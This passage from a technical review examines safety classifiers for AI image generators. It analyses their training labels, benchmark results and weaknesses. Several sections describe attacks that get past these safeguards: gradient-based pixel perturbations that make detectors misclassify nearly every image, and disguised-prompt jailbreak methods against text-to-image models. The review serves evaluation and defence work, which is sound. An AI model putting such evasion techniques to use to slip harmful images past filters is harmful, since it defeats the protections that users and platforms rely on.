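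In Google's fourth step, the training label comes from a new judgment of the picture, so a mistake in reading the prompt does not automatically carry over to the label. A misunderstanding of the policy probably would, because models from the same family made both judgments.

Zeng and colleagues say they checked label quality when building their internal benchmark, but not whether people did the checking. If Gemini supplied the test labels too, the detector would be marked correct when it copied Gemini's mistakes. One remedy is to use a judge that wasn't involved in the labelling. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which presents a method of making image generation safer, used two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, to label training images. It then repeated its tests with LlavaGuard, which had not been used for labelling or training, and the improvement remained.

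Another remedy is to have people audit a sample of the labels. Reviewers checked 4,500 of the roughly 1.5 million training examples in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) and found 94.3% correct. If Gemini's labels were equally good, about 8,500 of the 150,000 ordinary images would be mislabeled. Auditing Google's difficult images would be even more useful, since wrong labels should be most common there.

Zeng and colleagues defend automatic labels on the grounds that they make policy changes quick and cheap. A developer who decides to forbid all nudity, not only sexual acts, can rewrite the instructions and a few examples and have Gemini label the images again. For ShieldGemma 1, three people rated each of 15,000 texts. The same procedure for 150,000 images would take 450,000 ratings, and another 450,000 after each change of policy. This is a strong argument, because definitions of harm differ so much.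 LlavaGuard's precision on Google's sexual-content images rose from 47.6% to 67.2% without retraining when it applied Google's policy instead of its own.

The argument supports relabelling and retraining, but Google also lets users type in a new policy without retraining, and there is less evidence that this works. Zeng and colleagues did not tune the detector for any policy beyond the original three, and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that the detector is highly sensitive to how the user describes the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that researchers usually build and test such detectors under one fixed policy. It proposes training a detector under one policy and testing it under policies not used in training.

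### Shieldstral's new questions about old images

The French company Mistral got its difficult examples in a different way. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for text and images that answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Mistral had 45.2 million training samples from open text datasets but only about 4.5 million that included images. The company's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that unsafe images are scarce because a language model can write unsafe text but cannot make unsafe images. Google had its own image generator for making them.

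Altering images on a large scale is difficult, so Calvi and colleagues altered the questions:

1. They gathered images from moderation datasets and added harmless ones from general collections for recognising objects.
2. A language model wrote about 2,000 questions covering 14 kinds of harmful content. About 30% were reversed, as in "Is this image safe from violence?"
3. The language model also paired images with questions about a closely related category, to which the correct answer is "no".
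4. Another model scored every pair of image and question, and they removed those that seemed mislabelled. They filtered the plentiful negatives more strictly than the rare positives.

A hard negative for ShieldGemma 2 is a new harmless image, while one for Shieldstral can be a harmful image paired with a question about a harm it doesn't show. A violent image, for example, might be a positive for a question about violence and a negative for one about hate symbols. Because both examples use the same image, they match more closely than two separate images could, and the classifier can't use the generator's style or traces of an attack to tell which answer is correct.

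The protection does not extend to the broad question "Is this image unsafe?" Many of the negatives for that question are ordinary pictures from object-recognition collections, while the positives come from moderation datasets, so the detector could still learn to tell the collections apart. Asking new questions about the same images also adds no new kinds of harmful picture. If a filter misses stylised gore because its training images contained none, asking 2,000 questions about those images will not fix the problem.

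The model card, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives F1 scores on three sets of images:

| Test set | Shieldstral | OmniGuard | LlavaGuard | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 97.7 | 88.5 | 69.5 | 61.3 |
| UnsafeBench | 81.8 | 72.6 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| LlavaGuard's own | 72.0 | 71.7 | 81.4 | 56.2 |

Shieldstral's average of 83.8 is the highest of the detectors Mistral compared, and it has fewer than half as many parameters as OmniGuard, the next best. But the test sets define "unsafe" differently, and each favours detectors trained on similar definitions. LlavaGuard scores highest only on the set its developers made. ShieldGemma 2 scores 54.9 on UnsafeBench partly because it follows Google's narrower policies. Calvi and colleagues kept the test images out of training, but a detector can still benefit from training on other images in the same collections.

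They also did not train a version without the varied questions for images, so the contribution of those questions is unknown. Their only such comparisons used text, where adding unsafe texts written to fit one category but not a similar one raised recall from 46.0% to 95.0% and lowered precision from 90.8% to 75.9%. Google's difficult images, by contrast, had mostly improved precision. Hard examples evidently do not always reduce a detector's false alarms, and the effect probably depends on which errors it was making before.

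Shieldstral did best among the dedicated detectors on Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of forged records and dangerous diagrams, catching 44.0% of the harmful images and flagging none of the 200 harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues then tested a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, changing only the questions. It caught 49.8% when given one question about a general policy, and 80.4%, again with no false alarms, when given separate questions about an image's content, the harm it could do and how the image would help cause that harm. The researchers based the separate questions on the same five kinds of misuse that organise their benchmark, so the gain may be smaller for harms not listed in advance.

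## How existing detectors do on generated and attack-made images

Most results so far come from developers testing their own detectors. Two benchmarks with human labels, UnsafeBench and JailbreakDiffBench, compare detectors from many developers on the same images. Both find that widely used detectors miss a large share of unsafe generated images. But some of the gaps they report come from the make-up of the test sets, not from the detectors.

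### Real and generated images in UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used 158 phrases describing unsafe content to search LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of generated images. Two of the researchers labelled each image under 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy, ranging from sexual content and violence to deception and spam, and a third voted when they disagreed. They discarded 2,786 images that they could not classify, for example because of blur or illegible text. That left 5,060 real images, 36% unsafe, and 5,086 generated ones, 44% unsafe.

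They tested five conventional detectors and three vision-language models: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The table gives F1 scores for two categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dash means the detector does not cover the category.

| Detector | Training images | Sexual: real | Sexual: generated | Violence: real | Violence: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
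| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Q16 | Real | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Multi-headed classifier | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

Qu and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to training data. The best evidence is the contrast between NSFW_Detector and the multi-headed classifier, because both add a small trained part to CLIP. NSFW_Detector, which was trained on real images, was ahead by 0.09 on real sexual images, while the multi-headed classifier, which was trained on only 800 generated images, was ahead by 0.14 on generated ones.

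Training on real images does not always have this effect. Q16 was trained only on real images, yet it averages 0.53 on both real and generated images across the nine categories it covers. GPT-4V's overall score is also nearly the same on both, at 0.712 for real images and 0.707 for generated ones. Its score varied more with the wording of its instructions, ranging from 0.61 to 0.71.

The largest gaps are in other categories. GPT-4V's F1 fell from 0.718 on real spam to 0.171 on generated spam, and Q16's fell from 0.762 to 0.384 on deception. The multi-headed classifier's F1 rose from 0.209 to 0.744 on political images. All five detectors that cover hate scored lower on generated images, and all five that cover political content scored higher, regardless of their training data. The search phrases may have turned up different images in the two collections, with a different share of unsafe ones,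 and F1 rises with that share even if a detector's error rates stay the same. This explanation is more likely than distance from the training data, which would hardly shift such different detectors in the same direction.

The figures for hate show how much this can matter. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.533. GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%, for an F1 of 0.423. Those numbers fit together only if about 16% of the images in the category were hateful. With an even mix, the same error rates would have given both detectors an F1 of about 0.75. Qu and colleagues list hate among the worst-detected categories, but a good part of that is the rarity of hateful images in the test. (Some of it is real. Both detectors missed 58 hateful images, including tattoos of Neo-Nazi symbols.)

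To find out why detectors misclassify generated images, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified ones by content. The two features that stood out were painterly depictions of nudity or violence and grids of four or nine small pictures in one image. They took real images that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector or Q16 had recognised as unsafe, and made variants with an oil-painting style at six strengths and with grids of three sizes. After they removed variants whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. The detectors' accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grid finer.

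This only partly supports their explanation. The detectors had recognised every original, so their accuracy could only fall. The painted versions also passed through Stable Diffusion, which may leave traces in the images. Running the same images through Stable Diffusion without asking for a new style would be a useful control. The grids are cleaner evidence because making them required no generator.

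### How small pixel changes affect the detectors

Qu and colleagues also altered images that a detector had classified correctly and measured how often it was still right. They changed each pixel by at most 0.01, presumably as a fraction of the full brightness range. With random noise of that size, the conventional detectors were still right at least 99.9% of the time. They then used each detector's gradients to compute the most damaging changes, with the one-step method, a multi-step method and DeepFool. They left out GPT-4V, whose gradients are not public. Each cell below gives the percentage still classified correctly, first for real images and then for generated ones.

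| Detector | One-step | Multi-step | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 49.7 / 31.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 17.0 / 11.5 |
| Multi-headed classifier | 70.7 / 47.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 32.1 / 15.7 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 60.3 / 35.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.7 / 6.9 |
| NSFW_Detector | 60.3 / 45.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 42.3 / 32.5 |
| NudeNet | 10.5 / 7.6 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 9.2 / 8.2 |
| LLaVA | 78.4 / 64.8 | 71.2 / 58.7 | 45.8 / 46.9 |
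| InstructBLIP | 62.1 / 64.8 | 47.2 / 56.5 | 16.3 / 32.4 |

The paper summarises each detector's robustness as an average, which ranges from 29% to 51% for the conventional detectors. This average includes random noise, on which they score about 100%. An attacker can choose the method, so each detector's lowest score matters more, and it is 0.3% or less for every conventional detector.

The vision-language models look much more robust than the conventional detectors, but the multi-step attack was probably not working at full strength on them. It did more damage than DeepFool to every conventional detector, but less than DeepFool to both vision-language models. Qu and colleagues had to aim the attack at the wording of the model's answer, which is less direct than moving a score across a threshold.

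Most detectors were easier to fool on generated images. Qu and colleagues found that detectors tend to be less confident about these images, so a smaller change can flip their answer. Unfamiliarity with generated images can't fully explain this, because the multi-headed classifier was trained only on them and still dropped from 70.7% to 47.4% under the one-step attack.

These results are for an attacker who has the detector and tries to fool it. When a pixel-side attack gets an image past the safety filter, the changes to the image were made to fool the filter. This test does not measure how much such changes also mislead a detector.

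### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues then trained their own detector, PerspectiveVision, by further training LLaVA on a random 80% of the UnsafeBench images. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each training example pairs an image with a list of forbidden categories, and the model must answer whether the image is safe and, if not, which category it violates. The researchers varied the lists in two ways:

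1. They shuffled the categories and randomly removed some that did not apply to the image.
2. They paired each unsafe image with a list of categories that it did not violate, and changed the correct answer to "safe".

The second step makes the answer depend on the policy as well as the picture. Mistral's varied questions later did the same for Shieldstral. The researchers also trained two smaller CLIP-based detectors for comparison, one with a small network on top of the image encoder and one with learned text prompts. They tested all of these detectors and GPT-4V on the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench and on five outside datasets.

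| Test set | PerspectiveVision | CLIP, small network | CLIP, learned prompts | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, remaining 20% | 0.844 | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.717 |
| SMID (Q16's training images) | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.532 |
| Multi-headed classifier's images | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's images | 0.986 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.948 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.924 |
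| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.921 |

PerspectiveVision beats GPT-4V easily on UnsafeBench, but the comparison favours PerspectiveVision. Its training and test images came from the same searches, and the same three people labelled both sets. These labellers agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), so PerspectiveVision may have partly learned how they in particular decide doubtful cases.

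The high scores on the outside sets are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. As Qu and colleagues describe them, the self-harm and violence sets consist of unsafe images, and the NudeNet sample comes entirely from pornographic categories, so a detector that flagged everything would score 1 on these sets. Only SMID and the multi-headed classifier's images test for both missed unsafe images and false alarms, and PerspectiveVision scored 0.557 and 0.675 on them.

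The paper reports average scores on the outside sets of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the simple means of the scores in the table are 0.815 and 0.789. PerspectiveVision leads on both averages, but with the simple means its lead over the CLIP detector with learned prompts (0.802) shrinks to about 0.01.

Further training also made LLaVA much harder to fool. The resulting detector, PerspectiveVision, stayed right on 92.6% of UnsafeBench images under the multi-step attack and on 88.6% of the multi-headed classifier's images. Qu and colleagues do not describe adding altered images to the training data, so the improvement did not come from learning the traces of an attack. These figures may still overstate the detector's robustness, for the same reason that LLaVA's own figures may.

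### Ten generators in JailbreakDiffBench

To test image detectors, Jin and colleagues ran 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful prompts through ten generators. People then checked the images and kept 6,000 safe and 5,439 unsafe ones.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 0.769 |
| Multi-headed classifier | 53.5% | 4.2% | 0.870 |
| Multi-headed, further trained | 54.7% | 5.8% | 0.877 |
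| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | 0.699 |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.504 |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 0.704 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 0.918 |

Every detector except GPT-4o caught less than 55% of the unsafe images. Some of the misses may be due to differences between what the benchmark and the detectors count as harmful. The benchmark's prompt collection includes disinformation and copyright infringement, which together make up 22% of its 3,750 harmful prompts. If the unsafe images had the same mix, a detector that missed those two categories but caught everything else would have caught only 78%. OpenAI's service ranked the images barely better than chance. That is so low that a narrow policy or a problem in the set-up seems a likelier cause than an inability to recognise harmful images.

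The AUC column also mixes two kinds of measurement. The published values for LlavaGuard and GPT-4o exactly match those calculated from yes-or-no verdicts with the formula already used for the markers in NSFWCorpus. Jin and colleagues therefore apparently used graded scores only for the other detectors, so LlavaGuard's AUC of 0.704 is not evidence that it ranks images worse than the multi-headed classifier does.

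The table combines all ten generators and all the harmful prompts, so an average of 50% could mean 50% on each generator, or 90% on some and 10% on others. Jin and colleagues also didn't select images that had got past a filter, and such images could well be harder for detectors than the ones they tested.

### Prompts labelled unsafe that ask for nothing unsafe

Both benchmarks rely on people to decide what is unsafe. Many training sets and attack studies instead take their labels from a list of prompts or from a single judge.

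Annotators working for Jin and colleagues relabelled I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that researchers widely use as a source of unsafe requests, and judged 1,708 of them (36.3%) safe or irrelevant to image safety. They classed another 1,651 (35.1%) as requests for copyrighted material, a category that the original labels did not include. Only 1,344 (28.6%) asked for things such as violence, nudity, hate or disinformation. The share classed as sexual content fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. The annotators found a similar problem in prompts from the forum 4chan, where 371 of 500 were safe or irrelevant.

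If a developer generated one image from each I2P prompt and labeled them all "unsafe", 36% of the labels would be wrong, assuming every image matched its prompt. Under a policy that did not cover copyright, 71% would be wrong. The actual shares may be lower, because some harmless prompts may still produce unsafe images.

The same prompts make attacks look weaker and filters look stronger. Of 1,000 prompts with the same mix as I2P, 637 ask for something that Jin and colleagues would forbid. An attack that worked on half of those and none of the others would have a 32% success rate, or 14% if the judge ignored copyright. Muneer and Woo's figures for I2P may be low for the same reason.

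### Judges who flag different images

The four judges in *No Safe Dose* flagged between 1.21% and 12.76% of the same 7.94 million generated images, and the published overlaps imply that they differed in more than strictness. LlamaGuard-3 flagged the most images, so if strictness were the only difference, it would have flagged nearly all of the 96,000 that LlavaGuard did. It flagged only about a third of them, along with roughly 980,000 that LlavaGuard had passed.

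If two developers each used a different judge's flags as positives, their training sets would be almost entirely different, because both judges flagged only about 3% of the images that either one flagged. A detector trained on either set could score very well against its own judge's labels. One trained on LlavaGuard's labels would be penalized for flagging any of the 980,000, and one trained on LlamaGuard-3's labels would be penalized for flagging about 60,000 images that LlavaGuard considered unsafe.

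Requiring judges to agree produces cleaner positives but discards most of the flagged images. Among the images that LlavaGuard passed, at least one of the other three judges flagged 1.15 million, at least two flagged about 80,000, and all three flagged 7,122. The automatic judges agreed less on generated images, which a detector for generators has to learn from, than on real photographs. At least one of the four judges flagged about 16% of the generated images, compared with 6.1% of 1.5 million real photographs.

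Attack success rates inherit the problem. *No Safe Dose* trained one generator on images with no LlavaGuard flags and another on the unfiltered collection, then had all four judges rate the outputs of both:

| Judge | Filtered training data | Unfiltered training data |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% unsafe | 20.6% unsafe |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 9.2% | 12.0% |

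LlamaGuard-3 flagged ten times as many training images as LlavaGuard but only about half as many outputs. So a developer can't measure how strict a judge is on one set of images and use that to correct its results on another.

The generator with filtered training data scored as safer under all four judges, and comparisons made with a single judge are often sound even when the unsafe rates it gives are inaccurate. Comparisons between studies that used different judges can mislead. If one team had tested the filtered generator with LlavaGuard and another had tested the unfiltered one with LlamaGuard-3, they would have reported unsafe rates of 16.6% and 11.0%, and the safer generator would have looked worse. Qu and colleagues note that many studies count an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. On UnsafeBench, that pair had an F1 of 0.665. If its precision and recall were equal,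 about a third of its flags would be wrong and it would miss about a third of the unsafe images.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

These studies provide evidence on some of the reasons a detector can do well on its developer's test but badly in use.

**From photographs to generated images.** NSFW_Detector and the multi-headed classifier had opposite results on sexual images, which is the best example of how the change from photographs to generated images affects detectors. Qu and colleagues recommend the obvious remedy of adding generated images to the training data.

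PerspectiveVision's F1 was 0.844 on the Lexica images in UnsafeBench, most of which come from Stable Diffusion, but 0.675 on the multi-headed classifier's 800 images, which come from several generators. The labels for those 800 images cover five kinds of harm rather than the 11 that PerspectiveVision detects, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the change in generators.

Generators also differ in how often they produce damaged pictures, which can affect what a detector learns. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports that 80.0% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from a sample of 4chan prompts were damaged, for example by black patches or illegible text. None of the pictures from Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that generates images, were damaged. The study's safety checker passed 99.4% of the damaged pictures made from unsafe prompts. A developer who used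 Stable Diffusion pictures that passed the checker as negatives might teach a detector that garbled pictures are safe, which would not help it judge Janus Pro's undamaged ones.

Newer generators can also draw convincing records and diagrams. Zhu and colleagues collected such images from 2025 and 2026 generators, and LlavaGuard detected only 1.6% of the harmful ones (eight in 500), compared with 44.9% in JailbreakDiffBench. The two sets of images differed in both the generators used and the type of harm. On the newer images, Llama Guard 4 detected 14.6% from the image alone and 43.0% when it was also given the prompt, though a disguised prompt could remove that gain.

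Neither benchmark shows whether detection carries over from one attack to another. Qu and colleagues computed new alterations against each detector, and Jin and colleagues' table does not separate images by attack.

**From a test set to real traffic.** Unsafe images make up 48% of JailbreakDiffBench's image set and 40% of UnsafeBench, a far larger share than in ordinary use. In *No Safe Dose*, LlavaGuard flagged 18% to 29% of the images made from adversarial prompts and about 1% of those made from safe prompts. The study attributes that 1% to LlavaGuard's errors.

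A detector's precision falls when unsafe images are rare, as does the accuracy of labels on bypassed images. At the rates Jin and colleagues measured, 96% of GPT-4o's flags on their test set are right, but only 23% would be right if 1% of images were unsafe, and only 3% if 0.1% were. Azure's service catches only 21% of unsafe images, but 64% of its flags would be right if 1% of images were unsafe (its false positive rate rests on about seven false positives, so anything from 47% to 82% is plausible). In a million images of which 1% are unsafe, GPT-4o would miss about 1,400 unsafe images and wrongly block 28,700 safe ones, while Azure would miss 7,900 and wrongly block 1,200. Which is better depends on how bad it is to miss an unsafe image compared with blocking a customer's safe one.

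The safe images in traffic also differ from those in a test. Jin and colleagues chose their benign prompts by a harmfulness score, presumably taking the lowest, so their safe images are probably easier than average to classify. Qu and colleagues found theirs by searching for unsafe content, which makes them harder to classify. GPT-4o's false positive rate of 2.9% and GPT-4V's rate of 42.5% on hate are therefore not directly comparable, and neither can be used to forecast the rate in a working service.

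A developer can easily correct a detector's scores for a change in how common unsafe images are, if nothing else changes and the scores are accurate probabilities on the training mix. The developer multiplies the odds by the new ratio of unsafe to safe images and divides by the old one. For a detector trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of images are unsafe where the detector is used, the odds become 9 × 1/99, which is a probability of about 8%. No such formula exists for a new generator or a new attack, because the images themselves have changed and the developer needs examples to find out how much.

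## In-Generation Detection, a detector trained without attack examples

A developer may not need images from attacks to train a detector. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces In-Generation Detection (IGD), which checks a picture while the generator is still making it. (This is a different team from the one that published MMA-Diffusion.) The paper reports that IGD, trained without attack examples, recognised disguised prompts from five attacks about as well as undisguised ones. This result is the main published case against collecting bypassed outputs, but it is unclear whether IGD detects harm or only tells two collections of prompts apart.

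### Classifying the predicted noise

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove, using the current noisy picture *x*, the step *t* and the encoded prompt *c*:

εₜ = ε( *x*, *t*, *c* )

IGD passes this prediction to a small classifier *f*:

*y* = *f*( εₜ )

If *y* is 1, the picture counts as unsafe and generation stops. If *y* is 0, generation continues.

The prompt steers every prediction, so the predictions for a boat and a shooting differ even while both pictures still look like static. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) show how early the content is settled. They gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered with blood for the first step only, then switched to one about a dog on the grass, and the finished picture still contained blood.

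Yang, Shi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps and read the prediction at step 5, so stopping a request there skips 90% of the steps. Their classifier is a five-layer network. They used 1,400 prompts from I2P as positives, 200 from each of its seven categories, and 1,400 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as negatives. They labeled each example by its source collection and do not mention a judge checking the images.

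### Results on plain prompts and on five attacks

The plain test used 647 I2P prompts (100 per category, but only 47 for hate) and 647 COCO captions. IGD classified 90.96% of them correctly, with an AUC of 0.955. At a threshold that catches 95% of the I2P prompts, it would wrongly flag 26.1% of the captions.

The paper also gives the share of I2P prompts that IGD missed in each category, which adds up to 72 of 647. Together with the overall accuracy, this means that IGD flagged 88.9% of the I2P prompts and about 45 captions, or 7.0%. (The same tables compare IGD with generators altered to avoid nudity, but the figures for those generators look inverted. On a measure meant to count nudity, they score 96–99% for prompts about illegal activity and only 42–76% for sexual ones.)

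To test IGD against attacks, Yang, Shi and colleagues took 200 sexual prompts from I2P, applied five held-out attacks that change their wording, and added an equal number of COCO captions. IGD's overall accuracy was 93.94% and its AUC was 0.981.

| Prompts | Accuracy | AUC | False positives when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual I2P prompts, no attack | 94.25% | 0.980 | 6.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 94.00% | 0.983 | 7.5% |
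| Ring-A-Bell | 94.78% | 0.990 | 6.1% |
| SneakyPrompt | 93.25% | 0.978 | 7.5% |
| P4D | 93.00% | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| DiffZOO | 93.32% | 0.974 | 8.3% |

The attacks did not make unsafe prompts easier to detect, even though IGD's headline accuracy was three points higher on the attacked prompts than in the plain test. The first row shows that IGD did just as well on these sexual prompts before they were attacked, and the attacks changed its accuracy by about a point at most.

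These prompts were oddly easy to detect, though. IGD missed 12 of the 100 sexual prompts in the plain test but only 5 of these 200, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in several hundred times. The paper states that the 200 prompts are separate from the plain test set, but not that they are separate from the 200 sexual prompts used in training. If they overlapped with the training prompts, the attacks would have produced rewordings of training examples, and the results would overstate how well IGD detects attacks.

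### Why an attack on the prompt might not matter

Yang, Shi and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an attack changes a prompt's wording but not the image it produces. A disguised prompt helps the attacker only if it still produces the forbidden image, and the noise prediction reflects that image.

Two plots of plain sexual prompts and their Ring-A-Bell versions illustrate this. The two groups separate clearly when plotted by encoded text but overlap when plotted by predicted noise. Such plots reduce thousands of numbers to two dimensions, which can hide differences, and these cover only one attack. The similar results for all five attacks are better evidence.

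If the explanation is right, a detector does not need positive training examples from prompt-side attacks. A detector that recognises images made from plain unsafe prompts will also recognise the same images made from disguised ones, so a developer would do better to collect more varied harmful content. The exception is a system that also has an image filter, because the images that get past the filter are selected for being hard to detect. Yang, Shi and colleagues did not select their prompts by whether the resulting images got past such a filter.

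The argument does not carry over to attacks on pixels, which do not change what a picture shows but caused conventional detectors to misclassify nearly every image in Qu and colleagues' tests. Changes to a finished picture would not affect IGD, because it has already run by then. But many generators also edit pictures that users upload, and an altered upload could distort the noise prediction, which starts from that picture. Yang, Shi and colleagues did not test this, or an attack that searches for wording to fool IGD itself.

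### Comparisons that are missing

Yang, Shi and colleagues compared IGD with seven detectors, all of which judged the prompt rather than the finished image. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, whose text services the team used, also offer image moderation, but the comparison did not include it. The results therefore show that the predicted noise is a better guide than the prompt, but not that it is as good as the image. Later studies have compared similar detectors with image filters. Liu and colleagues report that Wukong, which reads the generator's internal features in the first steps, is about as accurate, and *InGuard* (2026) reports nearly the same for a check midway through generation.

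IGD has no second version trained with attack outputs among its positive examples. Its results show that a detector can do well on these attacks without such examples, but adding them might still have helped.

Accuracy also exaggerates IGD's lead over the text detectors, because it depends on the threshold. On the attack prompts, the text detector GuardT2I had an AUC of 0.969, close to IGD's 0.981, but its accuracy was 65.2%, compared with IGD's 93.9%. IGD had learned its threshold from I2P and COCO, the same collections used in the test. The threshold can have a large effect on accuracy. On plain prompts, a three-layer version of IGD had a slightly higher AUC than the five-layer version, but its accuracy was 50.15%, no better than guessing.

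### The most that a perfect detector could score

The biggest problem is that the positives and negatives come from different collections, and many of the positives may be harmless. Jin and colleagues' annotators judged 36.3% of I2P to be safe or irrelevant to image safety. Suppose that the test set has the same share, *h*, of harmless prompts labelled "unsafe", and that a perfect detector of harm flags every harmful prompt and nothing else. It would agree with 1 − *h* of the "unsafe" labels and with all of the "safe" ones. On a balanced test its accuracy would be

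½ [ (1 − *h*) + 1 ] = 1 − *h*/2 = 1 − 0.363/2 ≈ 82%.

IGD scored 91%. A detector can score higher than a perfect one only by flagging harmless prompts that come from I2P. IGD flagged 88.9% of the I2P prompts, and at most 63.7% were harmful, so harmless prompts that it flagged must make up at least 25.2% of the set. It therefore flagged at least 69% of the harmless I2P prompts but only 7% of the COCO captions, which are also harmless, so it must have distinguished the two groups by something other than harm.

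The ceiling of 82% is also too high. The 63.7% includes copyright requests (35.1%) and disinformation (10.2%), which are not among the seven categories that IGD was trained on. Without them, about 18% of I2P would count as harmful, and a perfect detector would score about 59%. The seven text detectors scored between 50.5% and 58.8% on the plain test. Some were also poor at ranking the prompts, but even a text detector that correctly identified which prompts were harmful would hardly have scored higher than the best of them.

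Two further results in the paper fit the explanation that IGD was learning to tell the collections apart. When Yang, Shi and colleagues gave the classifier the predictions from many steps together, its accuracy rose to 97.04%, so it must have flagged at least 94% of the I2P prompts. The extra information moved IGD further above the ceiling for a detector of harm. They also trained a version to sort prompts into the seven unsafe categories and a clean one. It recognised 94% of the clean prompts, but no more than 67% of those in any unsafe category.

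None of this contradicts the claim that the predicted noise reflects what the generator is drawing. I2P prompts come from people who used image generators, and they often ask for artwork, whereas COCO captions describe everyday photographs. A classifier could learn to tell artwork from photographs. In Yang, Shi and colleagues' plots, the predicted noise separates bicycles from boats as readily as safe subjects from unsafe ones, so the classifier had many differences unrelated to safety to learn from. It might then flag attack prompts because their images don't look like COCO photographs either.

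### How far the calculation can be trusted

The 36.3% share of harmless prompts is for all of I2P, and the test set has a slightly different mix. By I2P's original labels, sexual prompts make up 17.7% of the full collection and 15.5% of the test set, while hate prompts make up 3.9% of the collection and 7.3% of the test set. Jin and colleagues do not report how many prompts were harmless in each original category, so the harmless share of the test set could be somewhat higher or lower than 36.3%. It would have to be as low as about 12% for IGD's results to be consistent with a detector that caught every harmful prompt and flagged 7% of the harmless prompts in each collection.

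A more serious objection is that the annotators judged prompts, and a harmless prompt can produce a harmful picture. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), who introduced I2P in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, deliberately included prompts that do not mention anything inappropriate. In a separate experiment, they prompted Stable Diffusion with a country's name and the word "body". On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did. If many of the prompts that Jin and colleagues' annotators passed also produce harmful pictures, IGD was right to flag them.

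Measurements of the pictures suggest a higher ceiling. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) reports that the prompt filter of Midjourney, a commercial generator, would have blocked 34% of I2P. Of the prompts that the filter let through, about 1,100 gave an inappropriate picture at least half the time. Even if every blocked prompt would have done the same, about 2,000 of the 4,703 prompts would give a harmless picture more often than not. With one picture per prompt, at least 21% of the pictures would then be harmless, and a perfect detector would score at most 89%. IGD scores only two points above that, and the true ceiling is higher if the automatic detectors used for these measurements missed harmful pictures.

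Yang, Shi and colleagues also tested IGD on 500 toxic prompts from 4chan whose grammar resembles that of COCO captions, which partly controls for style. IGD's accuracy was 89.7%, so it evidently does more than recognise the captions' grammar. But Jin and colleagues' annotators judged 371 of 500 prompts from 4chan safe or irrelevant. If these are the same 500, a perfect detector would score about 63%. Detoxify, a classifier of insulting text, scored 99.7%, so rude words alone were enough to tell these prompts from captions.

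A better test would add harmless artwork requests written by the same users who wrote the I2P prompts. If IGD flagged few of them, the 82% calculation would be much less convincing.

### Re-tests on newer generators

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. They adapted IGD on 200 harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones and tested it on 1,600 others. It wrongly flagged 15.8% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 16.2% with version 3.5. These rates are far below 69%, so IGD can evidently learn to pass harmless prompts on risky subjects when its training includes some. Li and colleagues do not report how many it flagged before the adaptation.

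They also tested IGD on five generators, each time setting the threshold so that IGD wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that IGD and their own detector, CSTI, flagged.

| Generator | IGD: I2P, nudity | IGD: MMA-Diffusion | CSTI: MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.8% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.5% | 87.9% | 90.3% |
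| SDXL | 89.4% | 72.6% | 92.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 84.1% | 59.3% | 78.4% |
| Z-Image | 92.3% | 36.9% | 92.9% |

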